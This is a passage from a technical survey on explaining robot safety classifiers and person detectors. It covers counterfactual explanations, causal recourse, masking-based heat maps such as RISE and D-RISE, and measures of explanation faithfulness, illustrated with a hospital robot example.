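$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Adding absolute changes tends to leave most features as they were, and the division puts metres and volts on a common scale. The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the search proposes. In one of their examples, a neural network predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 48, they searched for changes that would lower the prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the search proposed a grade average of −1.6. With the formula above, it left the grade average unchanged and lowered the test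 score to 32.4.

This distance reflects how much a feature varies in the data, which can differ from how hard the feature is to change. EASE's training cases are spread evenly over each feature's range, so the MAD is about a quarter of the range. That is 17.5 cm/s for the robot's speed and 12.5 m for the doctor's position along the ward. The formula treats these as equally large changes, although an operator can change the speed with one command and may have no control over where the doctor stands.

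### Suggestions that someone can act on

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduces DiCE, a method that lets the user specify which features may change and within what range. In a hospital, the patient's age would stay fixed, and the range for the robot's speed would end at the certified limit. Peddi and Bezzo's second decision tree follows the same principle by splitting only on the robot's speed and lane. To keep the number of changes small, DiCE ends its search by restoring slightly changed features to their original values, one by one, as long as the counterfactual keeps its new label.

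Because the nearest counterfactual may still be impractical, DiCE returns several that differ from each other. It looks for the set $c_1,\dots,c_k$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

where $y$ is the desired label. The determinant of $K$ rewards variety. For two suggestions at distance $d$ from each other it equals $1-1/(1+d)^2$, which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. On four data sets about income, loans and bail, nearly all of DiCE's suggestions were distinct and got the desired label, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten at a time. The price is that varied suggestions lie further from the original case. Newer methods, such as the one in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*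 (2026), still build on DiCE.

Plausibility is harder to ensure. A search that changes each feature separately can propose that someone get a higher degree and become younger. Mothilal and colleagues use known causal relationships to filter out such suggestions afterwards. One of DiCE's suggestions for earning more was to get married, because married people in the data had higher incomes.

In the three-input example, where all three features are true, the smallest change that clears the alarm is for the person to step away. Neither slowing the robot nor clearing the view is enough alone. If the person is a patient who has to stay in bed, the software can hold the person's distance fixed, and the smallest change is then to both slow the robot and clear the view.

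DiCE's formula selects these two suggestions. With Mothilal and colleagues' settings ($\lambda_1=0.5$, $\lambda_2=1$) and distance measured as the share of features that differ, the pair scores −0.5, the lowest of any pair. Pairing "the person steps away" with "the person steps away and the robot slows down" scores −0.19, which is worse because the second suggestion adds little to the first.

A counterfactual describes only some of the features the prediction depends on, so Wachter and colleagues warn against inferring that the features it leaves out have no effect. An operator who saw only "the person steps away" might draw that conclusion about speed and visibility.

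### Guarantees that cannot all hold

Now suppose that a person is near and the robot is fast, but the view is clear. Slowing the robot is enough to turn off the alarm. If a trolley then blocks the view, the alarm comes back on even though the robot is still slow. If the person had left instead, the alarm would have stayed off regardless of speed and view.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formalize this distinction in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. A "credulous" sufficient reason changes the label if all other features stay as they are, and a "sceptical" one changes it whatever values the others take. Nearly all existing methods produce the credulous kind. An operator who gets such a suggestion should also be told what has to stay the same, for example "slow down, as long as the view remains clear".

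It would be better to offer only sceptical suggestions, but sometimes there are none. Amgoud and Cooper define nine desirable properties and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. By one of these results, no method can do all of the following for every classifier and every case:

- return at least one suggestion
- use only feature values that differ from the present ones
- guarantee a different label whatever the remaining features do

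The three-input classifier predicts "safe" when nobody is near, the robot is fast and the view is occluded. A person's arrival would change the label to "unsafe", but not if the robot also slowed down and the view cleared, so no change guarantees an "unsafe" label.

Limiting suggestions to features that someone can control may also leave nothing to suggest. If all three features are true and the operator controls only the speed, no counterfactual exists. The software should then report that slowing down will not clear the alarm. A method that always returns a suggestion would have to propose changing a feature the operator cannot control.

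### Searching with queries alone

The original version of DiCE follows the slope of the classifier's score, so it needs a score that varies smoothly and access to the classifier's internals. EASE's boosted trees have no useful slope because their score changes in steps. Methods that only query the classifier have to try different inputs until one gets the other label.

The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes one such method, CFNOW, which first looks for any input that gets the other label, however distant, and then refines it. Maratea and Lugubre, in *BoXoR-C*, start from recorded cases instead. They take the nearest ones with the other label and test points along the path from the present case to each of them. They then set each feature of the resulting counterfactual back to its original value in turn. If the original label returns, the change to that feature was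 necessary.

When the operator can control only one or two features, a simple search over a grid of values is enough. Trying every speed in EASE from 30 to 100 cm/s in steps of 1 cm/s takes 71 queries, or about 5 milliseconds. Adding the battery charge in steps of 0.1 V raises this to 994 queries and 70 milliseconds. The search finds the smallest change on the grid and every other speed at which the classifier predicts success, so an operator could choose one well inside a safe range.

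Larger problems need a shortcut. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) explain neural networks that control machines. Before the machine goes into use, they approximate the network with a surrogate, a decision tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch. To explain an action, the software searches the branches nearest to the current state for a similar state with a clearly different action. It then runs the network on that state and reports the network's action. Errors in the surrogate therefore cannot make the explanation false, but they can make the search miss a closer counterfactual.

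On average this took 0.21 seconds for a balancing pendulum and 0.036 seconds for a vessel with three thrusters docking in a harbour. Gjærum and colleagues did not test whether people understood the results.

In the pendulum example, preferring counterfactuals that change few features can also produce physically impossible states. The network receives the horizontal and vertical positions of the pendulum's free end, which always lies on a circle, and changing only one coordinate almost always takes the end off that circle. Gjærum and colleagues solved this by building the surrogate on the pendulum's angle instead. For the vessel, they expect independent features to be much harder to find. Engineers could also add known relationships between features to the search as constraints, but they may not know all of them.

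### When the operator follows the suggestion

Someone working beside a robot can change its state by slowing it, stepping back or moving an obstacle. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the state is "actionable" in this setting, although Gjærum and colleagues argue that it does not, because nobody can change the state. An operator may well read "the prediction would be safe if the robot were faster" as an instruction to speed it up. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes only what the model would predict, which need not match reality.

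A change that alters the prediction may not alter the real situation. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) point out in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that learned models generally predict badly once people start to intervene on the inputs. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), they give the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screening while being just as infectious. Similarly, if EASE got a patient's free-will profile from a form, changing the entry from "inattentive" to "focused" could clear an alarm without making the patient any more attentive.

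König and colleagues tested this on simulated people whose true outcomes they could compute. In the three of four settings where some features were symptoms or side effects of the outcome, ordinary counterfactuals almost never improved the real outcome. For example, people were told to add more contributions to their GitHub profiles to be rated better programmers.

In the fourth setting, every feature was a real cause. A method that accounted for the causal links between features still improved the outcome only about half the time, because its target was a predicted probability of 0.5. A search on a safety classifier has the same weakness if it stops as soon as the score crosses the alarm threshold. Engineers should set its target score well below that threshold.

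König and colleagues' method suggests changes only to causes of the outcome and lets the user require a higher probability of improvement. It needs a causal model, which is rarely available, and its suggestions take more effort to carry out. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), existing methods are still typically designed only to change the prediction.

The other danger is that the search can land on the classifier's errors more often than random sampling would. Suppose a mission would really fail at any speed below 70 cm/s, but the classifier wrongly predicts success at 52 and 53 cm/s. Testing random speeds would seldom reveal the error, but a search that starts at 40 cm/s and looks for the nearest predicted success will find 52 every time. EASE's classifier misses 4.2% of failures in a random sample, but it could be wrong about a much larger share of the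 changes such a search proposes.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, measured how common such pockets might be. They call a counterfactual justified if a path connects it to a correctly classified training example without the label changing on the way. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a pocket where no training example supports the label. They searched around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training example with the other label. Depending on the data and the classifier, 29% to 81% of cases had at least one unjustified pocket within that distance.

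They then ran three query-only methods on the cases where such pockets made up more than a quarter of the nearby inputs with the other label. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals were justified. LORE, which fits a small tree around the case, did at least as well as the other two on every data set, probably because it minimises the number of changed features rather than the distance. Its counterfactuals may therefore lie further from the case and from the pockets around it.

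These figures are not error rates, because whether a label is justified does not determine whether it is correct. They do show that closeness, which defines a good counterfactual, leads the search towards places where little evidence supports the classifier's labels. Checking for justification requires the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished classifier may not have.

### Testing suggestions before showing them

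The best protection is to run a reference check on each suggestion before the operator sees it. In EASE, the model checker would test the changed mission, and the suggestion would be kept only if the estimated probability of success was high enough. If the hospital required at least 0.8, the change to 85 cm/s would pass, because the model checker's interval for it started at 0.87. The change to 52 cm/s in the invented example would fail, and the search would continue. Each rejected suggestion is also a failure that the predictor missed, and engineers can add it to the training data.

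If no suggestion passes, the system should tell the operator that there is no confirmed way to clear the alarm. This is more useful than offering the best of several unconfirmed suggestions.

Checking time depends on the reference check used. EASE's model checker would need about 22 minutes to check three suggestions one after another. That may be acceptable while staff prepare a mission, since EASE's features describe the mission's starting conditions, but not once the patient is walking. The collision simulator that Jafarian and colleagues used for a robot arm needs only about 0.09 seconds per position, so it could check three suggestions before the operator finished reading the alarm.

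A reference check can also miss problems, because it can confirm only what its own model covers. Testing only the final state may not be enough. A mission that starts at 85 cm/s can be safe even if suddenly accelerating to that speed beside an elderly patient is not. If a change happens mid-mission, the simulation therefore has to include the change.

### Answers from the robot's own safety rules

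Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, avoid the black box altogether. Their robot decides whether to continue, slow down or stop by checking explicit constraints, and it answers questions from the same constraints. At each moment $t$ it holds a safety state

$$S_t = \langle H_t, R_t, E_t, P\rangle$$

which describes the human, the robot and the environment, along with a set $P$ of certified limits such as a minimum separation distance. The robot's task plan proposes an action. If the action would violate a constraint, the safety controller replaces it with a safer one. The robot then records the state, the chosen behaviour $u_t$ and the set $C_t$ of active constraints.

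This record gives the robot a separate procedure for each kind of question. For "why did you stop?", it looks up the constraint that triggered the stop. For "why didn't you continue lifting?", it finds the limit that further lifting would have violated. For "what if I step back?", it builds a hypothetical state with the worker further away and checks the constraints again. The limits in $P$ stay the same whatever the worker asks. The robot also keeps track of which worker or obstacle the conversation is about, so the worker can ask follow-up questions.

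Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot carrying a steel beam across a construction site. A forklift crosses its field of view, and the robot pauses because its confidence in what it can see drops below the required minimum. When a worker asks why, the robot answers that something is blocking its view in Zone C, and confirms that it is the forklift near the column. The worker then asks what would happen if he guided the robot past by hand. The robot replies that it can switch to a manual-follow mode if he stays within one metre on its right side. He agrees, and the robot changes mode.

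The prototype has three main rules:

| Condition | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Worker closer than the minimum distance | Stop |
| Visibility confidence below the minimum (0.6 in one example) | Pause |
| Worker in the guidance zone | Follow manually |

The rules alone do not explain why manual guidance is allowed. The forklift still blocks the view when the worker gets into position, so the conditions for pausing and for following both hold. Elsewhere Xu and colleagues mention a 1.5 m safety zone around the robot, which a worker one metre away would violate. The outcome depends on a fixed order of priority among the rules and presumably on separate limits for manual mode. Xu and colleagues mention the order but do not give it. Keeping the limits unchanged makes the what-if answer safe only if someone has certified the manual mode and the switch into it.

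Xu and colleagues demonstrate the system with a scripted example. The system is entirely rule-based and does not account for uncertainty in the sensor readings. It has not been tested in a user study, so it is unknown whether workers would ask such questions or understand the answers.

The main advantage over black-box counterfactuals is that the same rules produce both the explanation and the robot's behaviour. If the robot answers that it could continue once its visibility confidence reached 0.6, it will apply exactly that condition. Its behaviour cannot change unexpectedly between tested points, though a faulty sensor can still give the wrong confidence. The system does not search for changes, so the worker has to think of one for the robot to evaluate.

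Rules like these cannot replace a classifier such as EASE's, because no one has a short list of conditions under which a patient will finish a walk in time. But a robot could use both. It could search its classifier for possible changes, discard any that a certified limit forbids, and run the slower reference check on the rest to estimate whether they would help.

### Changes to the past

All the counterfactuals so far change the present situation, but sometimes the useful change is earlier, for instance when a robot has already turned into a corridor where it cannot see. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, study robots controlled by behaviour trees, which are branching sets of condition checks and commands that the robot runs through repeatedly. Their software builds a causal model from the tree's structure and knowledge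 about the environment. It also stores past states and decisions, so an explanation can refer to an earlier moment and a person can ask follow-up questions.

The method answers questions of the form "why A and not B?". In one example, a robot runs a memory exercise and ends it after a wrong answer. A caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence. The robot answers that the user's frustration was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. On simulated trees, the method answered in real time and was faster and more often correct than a language model.

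The method needs access to the tree and a correct description of how the environment behaves, so it is not model-agnostic. Querying a safety classifier cannot supply that description. The classifier can label a situation in which nobody is near, but someone would need a causal model or a simulator to work out whether the person would have been near if the robot had stopped ten seconds earlier.

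## Masking parts of the image: explaining a camera that looks for people

Weights, rules and counterfactuals need inputs that mean the same thing in every case, as robot speed does. But many safety decisions start from a camera and an object detector, a neural network that draws labelled boxes around the people and things in each frame. The detector's inputs are pixels, 921,600 of them in a 720 by 1,280 frame. A pixel may show a worker's sleeve now and the wall behind it a second later, so a weight for that pixel means nothing in a later frame.

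*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides whole regions of the image at random and records how the network's score changes. It doesn't hide individual pixels because there are far too many combinations to sample, and scattered changes to single pixels can shift the score sharply.

### Averaging random masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) was designed for classifiers that give one score to a whole picture. It works as follows:

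1. Fill a small grid, 7 by 7 cells in the original tests, with random ones and zeros.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, smoothing the edges between cells, and shift it by a random amount.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which blacks out the regions where the mask is zero.
4. Query the classifier and record the score.
5. Repeat thousands of times, then average the masks, weighting each by its score.

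For $N$ masks $M_i$ and an image $I$, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of a mask. This estimates the average score over all masks that leave the pixel visible. Software displays the values as a heat map, usually with red for the highest.

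The three-input classifier can be adapted to an image in which the inputs are a person's head, torso and legs. Suppose a network gives "person" a score of 0.9 when the head and at least one of the other two parts are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. If the masks leave each part visible half the time, RISE gives the head 0.7, and the torso and legs 0.5 each. A patch of wall with no effect on the score gets 0.4, the average score over all masks. A RISE value is therefore meaningful only in comparison with those of other regions. Subtracting 0.4 from the three body-part values and doubling the results gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the weights LIME assigns when all perturbations count equally.

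In one photograph, a network reported a cow among some sheep, and the heat map for "cow" centred on the only black sheep. The maps can be noisy, because a few thousand masks are a small sample. Petsiuk and colleagues published examples with obvious background noise, although *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for detectors, calls the maps noise-free.

### Scoring one box among many

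A detector returns a list of boxes, so RISE has no single score to use as a weight. If two people are in view and a mask covers one of them, the highest "person" score in the frame may not change at all. D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, built for this case, starts from the one detection to be explained, $d_t$, and compares it with every box $d_j$ that the detector proposes for the masked image:

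$$s(d_t,d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

The first factor, intersection over union, is the area that the two boxes $L_t$ and $L_j$ share divided by the area they cover together. The second measures how similar their lists of class probabilities $P$ are. The third, $O_j$, is the detector's confidence that box $L_j$ contains any object. Because the factors multiply, a box scores well only if its location and class probabilities both match closely and its $O_j$ is high. The mask's weight is the score of the best-matching box.

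Suppose a mask covers the head of the person on the left. The detector still proposes a box there, with the same class, an overlap of 0.8 with the target and a confidence of 0.3, so the product is 0.24. The box around the person on the right keeps its confidence of 0.95 but overlaps the target by only 0.05, so its product is about 0.05. The mask's weight is the larger product, 0.24, which reflects the detector's lower confidence in the person on the left.

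### A workspace with a person and a robot arm

*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) tests these methods on images from two robot installations. The first is a workspace that a person shares with a robot arm. Three cameras took 96 images there, 18 of them for testing, and each image shows at most one human and one gripper. The second is a table where an arm assembles battery kits, photographed from above. There are only seven images of it, with five types of object and often several batteries side by side. The researchers explained detections in all seven, including those used to train the detector.

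The detector was YOLOv8, a widely used network that finds all objects in one pass. Its standard software reports only the most likely class for each box, so Andres and colleagues dropped the class factor and scored each box by overlap times confidence. If a mask made the detector relabel the person as a gripper in the same place, the score would not fall, a drawback they don't discuss.

Andres and colleagues compared three ways of making masks. A sliding window blacks out one small square at a time. RISE blacks out random cells of a grid. MFPP (morphological fragmental perturbation pyramid) divides the image into segments of similar pixels at several scales, then hides random segments, so the masks follow the outlines of objects. They combined these segment masks with the detection score and called the result D-MFPP.

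### Why a second person spoils the usual test

A common test of a heat map is deletion, which removes pixels in the order of importance given by the map and measures how quickly the detector's score falls. A small area under the score curve is supposed to indicate a good explanation. With two people in view, however, an accurate map can get a poor result. Suppose the detector finds both people with a confidence of 0.9, and the map for the left-hand person is accurate. That person's box disappears once 10% of the pixels are gone, but the other person's box lasts until 80% are gone. Because ordinary deletion counts any "person" box, the score stays at 0.9 until 80% of the pixels are gone, and the area under the curve is 0.72.

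D-Deletion, the measure that Andres and colleagues introduced, follows only the box being explained:

1. Rank the pixels by the heat map and remove the top $k$.
2. Run the detector on what is left.
3. Discard every box that has another class or whose overlap with the original box is at most a threshold $\gamma$.
4. Record the highest remaining confidence, or zero if no box remains.
5. Increase $k$, repeat, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

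In the example, the area is now 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the map passes. These are their results with 5,000 masks for RISE and D-RISE and 1,000 samples for LIME. Lower scores are better for both kinds of deletion. The pointing rows give the share of cases in which the map's brightest point lay inside the object's box.

| | LIME | RISE | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, deletion | 0.076 | 0.183 | 0.126 |
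| Human, D-Deletion | 0.063 | 0.124 | 0.082 |
| Human, pointing | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Gripper, deletion | 0.469 | 0.264 | 0.278 |
| Gripper, D-Deletion | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Single battery, deletion | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.621 |
| Single battery, D-Deletion | 0.281 | 0.436 | 0.031 |
| Single battery, pointing | 32% | 1% | 100% |
| Workspace average, D-Deletion | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| Battery kit average, D-Deletion | 0.084 | 0.147 | 0.034 |

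The battery results support using both D-RISE and D-Deletion. LIME and RISE produce one map for the whole class, which rarely singles out the battery being explained. D-RISE singles it out every time but scores a poor 0.621 on ordinary deletion because the other batteries are still visible.

In the results of Andres and colleagues, LIME is ahead on every measure for the human, the class that matters most for safety, although they conclude that D-RISE consistently outperforms LIME and RISE. D-RISE has the better workspace average only because it does better on the gripper. The researchers note that LIME's segments suit large objects, and no image in this set contained a second person, which could have made LIME's explanations less accurate. The sample is also so small that D-RISE's 87.5% for pointing means it missed in one or two images.

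D-RISE's scores for the gripper are also odd, at 0.278 on deletion but 0.006 on D-Deletion, although no image contains a second gripper. The detector must still be reporting a gripper after the real one is removed, either somewhere else or in a box that no longer overlaps enough with the original. An engineer would want to know which, since a detector that reports grippers in blacked-out images may be unreliable in other ways.

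### More masks, larger images, other models

The number of masks affects D-Deletion as follows:

| Masks | D-RISE, workspace | D-MFPP, workspace | D-RISE, battery kit | D-MFPP, battery kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| 5,000 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.041 |

D-MFPP does better with 500 masks, and D-RISE does better with 10,000. Small differences mean little here, because D-MFPP did worse in the workspace with 1,000 masks than with 500, and the paper gives two values for D-RISE with 5,000 masks on the battery kit, 0.034 in one comparison and 0.043 in another.

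The sliding window produced no explanation for the human with squares of either 32 or 64 pixels, probably because a small square never hides enough of a person to affect the detection. Similarly, covering only the torso in the invented picture leaves the score at 0.9 because the legs are still visible, and covering only the legs also leaves it at 0.9. A method that hides one part at a time would therefore identify only the head as important.

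Smaller images gave worse explanations. With a mask grid of 8 by 8, D-Deletion rose from 0.051 at 720 × 1,280 pixels to 0.100 at half that width and height, and to 0.121 at a quarter. But Andres and colleagues trained a new detector for each image size, so differences between the detectors may have contributed. Model size had no clear effect. From the smallest version of YOLOv8 to the largest, D-Deletion was 0.093, 0.229, 0.044 and 0.157.

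A finer mask grid doesn't reliably help either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested RISE on images of industrial products. Moving from an 8 by 8 to a 16 by 16 grid worsened the deletion score for all four networks, in one case from 0.66 to 0.99. However, the test of the finer grid used only 50 images. A finer grid also needs more masks to give a stable average.

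### Thousands of queries for one frame

Each mask requires one query to the detector. With 5,000 masks, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for D-RISE on an older YOLO detector and 170 seconds on a slower two-stage detector, using a data-centre graphics processor. The same queries can be used to explain every box in the frame. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers 2,100 frames in 70 seconds. Cutting the number of masks to 500 would reduce the time to 7 seconds, in which a person moving at 2 m/s covers 14 m. Masking is therefore fast enough for reviewing a saved frame after an unexplained stop, but too slow for deciding what to do during the stop.

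Since then, researchers have tried to avoid most of the queries. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) searches for explanations of all detected objects at once, which takes a tenth of the queries when there are ten objects. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) presents IncX, a tool that computes one D-RISE map for the first frame of a video, then moves and rescales that map as the object's box moves. On one set of driving videos, this cut the explanation time for a YOLO detector from 44.8 to 1.2 seconds.

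In the IncX paper's twelve comparisons, the method is 6 to 161 times faster, and the gain exceeds 100 times only once, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude in most cases. Even the fastest result takes just over a second. The method also assumes that objects are rigid and don't rotate, which is reasonable for cars but not for a worker who bends down and turns around. A map carried over from an earlier frame can't show that the detector has switched from the worker's head to something behind it. IncX partly makes up for this by querying the detector again to find a region of the current frame that is enough for the detection by itself.

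### What a heat map shows about a detected person

The most useful thing an operator can learn from a heat map is that the detector has mistaken an object for a person. If the robot has stopped for a coat on a hook, the box around the coat already makes that mistake obvious. The heat map also shows which part of the coat caused it, perhaps a reflective stripe, which helps the engineer who has to fix the detector more than the operator who has to restart the robot.

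A map can also show that a detector relies on a shortcut that accuracy figures don't reveal. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on photographs in which a blue dot marked the corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they put the dot on an empty background, the detector reported a hydrant, and D-RISE highlighted the dot.

Such a shortcut is easy to miss. In the images of a shared workspace that Andres and colleagues studied, faces were blurred to protect anonymity, and the maps for the human centred on the head. That focus seems sensible, as D-RISE maps for people generally emphasise the upper body, but if the training images were also blurred, the detector may have learned to look for a blurred patch. The heat map would look the same in either case. Running the detector on unblurred frames would show whether it relies on the blur.

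Brightness outside the box is also easy to misread. Every irrelevant pixel gets some brightness, such as the 0.4 for the patch of wall, and most of the frame is background. So although only about 20% of the total brightness in D-RISE's maps for the human lay inside the person's box, the detector may not have relied mostly on the background. The map also doesn't show how far away the person is, which determines whether the robot has to stop.

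### The person the detector missed

A missed person is the more dangerous error, and it is harder to explain because there is no box to start from. D-RISE can work with any box, however, including one drawn by hand. Petsiuk and colleagues drew one around a backpack that their detector had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They suggest that in such cases the detector picked up relevant features but lost the object at a later step, such as the one that removes overlapping boxes. A blank map would suggest that the detector never learned the features.

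A map can also be blank simply because detection software usually discards boxes below a confidence threshold, which Andres and colleagues set at 0.7. If a missed person's confidence score stays below the threshold under every mask, every mask gets a weight of zero. Engineers therefore have to give the method access to the low-confidence boxes before they draw any conclusion from a blank map.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, measured how often such explanations succeed. They divide the image into about 100 segments and add them one at a time to a blank picture. At each step they choose the segment that does most to make the detector find the target when only the chosen segments are visible and miss it when they are hidden. When the detector Grounding DINO had missed an object in an everyday photograph, showing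 it only the selected segments led it to detect the object in 41% of cases, compared with 27% for D-RISE. For rare kinds of object, the figures were 30% and 19%.

A successful selection works like a counterfactual, showing that the detector would have found the object if the rest of the picture had been hidden. Chen and colleagues use this to identify what interfered, such as a similar object nearby or a confusing background. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the search tries thousands of artificial pictures and needs only one that works. Moving the suspected object out of the scene and taking another photograph would be a better test. In more than half of the cases, no selection restored the detection.

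The search also takes many queries, because ranking 100 segments this way means testing 5,050 combinations with two queries each. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, avoid the full ranking with a method called TRACE. It draws random sets of a fixed number of segments, keeps the best-scoring sets, and draws the next round mostly from segments that recur in them. The number of queries for this search no longer depends on how finely the image is divided. They tested TRACE on image classifiers and on language models that answer questions about pictures, but not on detectors that look for people.

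All of these methods need the location of the missed person. After an incident, an investigator can draw a box around the person. While the robot is running, another sensor might supply the location, such as a laser scanner that registers an obstacle where the camera detects nobody. *LFA* (2026), which addresses automated driving, instead trains a monitor to predict whether a frame contains any missed object. The monitor uses the detector's internal layers, so it is not model-agnostic. Its warning applies to the whole frame, so an operator would know that the camera had probably missed something but would still have to find it.

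## How to measure whether an explanation matches the classifier

One query is enough to check a counterfactual, but not a set of weights, Shapley values or a heat map. Researchers have proposed several general measures of faithfulness for these, but the measures don't always rank the same explanation highest. We can see why with the three-input classifier, because we know its score for every input.

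The alarm to explain is again the one where a person is near ($N$), the robot is fast ($F$) and the view is occluded ($O$). The score is 0.9. It falls to 0.1 if the person leaves, or if the robot slows down and the view clears. The methods so far have given these attributions, among others:

| Attribution | $N$ | $F$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all perturbations weighted equally | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
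| Shapley values, compared with an empty, quiet room | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

### How well the surrogate fits

The cheapest check on a LIME explanation uses the errors left over from fitting it. With $\bar f$ as the weighted average score, the weighted R-squared is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

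It is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every score and 0 if it does no better than the average.

For the three-input alarm, R-squared is 0.73 with equal weights, 0.77 at LIME's default kernel width and 0.91 at a width of 0.5. As the width approaches zero, R-squared approaches 1 and the surrogate becomes $0.1 + 0.8N$. This surrogate gives a score of 0.9 when a person is near, the robot is slow and the view is clear, but the true score is 0.1. The error barely affects R-squared because the kernel gives that input almost no weight. An engineer who chose the kernel with the best fit would get an explanation that omits one of the two ways to clear the alarm.

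A low R-squared means that a weighted sum describes the classifier badly even on the perturbations used to fit it. A high R-squared is better evidence that the explanation matches the classifier if the engineer computes it on new situations like those the robot meets.

### Removing features in order of importance

The deletion test used for heat maps also works for tables of features, where baseline values replace the features in order of importance. If $x^{(k)}$ is the case after $k$ deletions and there are $M$ features, the result is the average

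$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{k=0}^{M} f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)$$

As with heat maps, a low value is good. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a high value is good. With "false" as the baseline for all three features, the results are:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Mean | Scores during insertion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N, F, O$ | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |
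| $F, N, O$ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| $F, O, N$ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.30 |

Here the deletion result depends only on whether $N$ is ranked first, and the insertion result only on whether it is ranked last. All three attributions above rank $N$ first, so they get identical results on both tests, even though one gives speed a weight of zero and another gives it 0.2.

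Deletion also stops being informative once the score is close to zero. In the failing mission from the hospital system EASE, replacing the robot's speed alone removes nearly all of the predicted chance of failure. Unless a later deletion raises it again, the rest of the curve is almost useless for judging the order of the other six features.

A more serious problem is that deletion, like LIME's sampling, creates inputs that could not occur, and the score may change only because an input contradicts itself. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly this can distort the results. One of the networks it tests checks program code for security flaws. For one piece of code, two explanation methods ranked quite different words highest, but deleting the top 20% from either ranking lowered the score by about 72%. Deleting a random 20% lowered it more, by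 88%.

They found the same with photographs. On two of three image collections, random deletion did better than most of the ten explanation methods. A separate detector of unusual inputs flagged 10% of the original photographs in one collection and 64% of those with parts deleted. When they pasted only the important parts onto a black background, the detector flagged 99.99%.

A deletion test should therefore include random rankings for comparison. If the random rankings do as well as the explanation, the test provides no evidence for the explanation. EASE is less exposed to this problem because its training features are drawn independently.

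OpenXAI, an open-source benchmark for explanation methods, uses a related pair of measures called prediction gaps. One changes only the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest, and the other changes only the rest:

$$\mathrm{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{top } k \text{ changed}}\,|f(x)-f(x')|, \qquad \mathrm{PGU} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{others changed}}\,|f(x)-f(x')|$$

A good explanation has a large gap for the important features (PGI) and a small one for the unimportant features (PGU). Suppose $k$ is 1 and each changed feature becomes true or false at random. An explanation that ranks $N$ first has a PGI of 0.4 and a PGU of 0.2. One that ranks $F$ first has a PGI of 0 and a PGU of 0.4, so it is clearly worse on both measures.

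The gaps use absolute differences, so they cannot detect a wrong sign. An explanation in which high speed makes the robot safer would pass as easily as the correct one. If the random changes are too small to cross a step in a tree-based classifier's score, both gaps are zero for every explanation.

### Predicting how much the score will change

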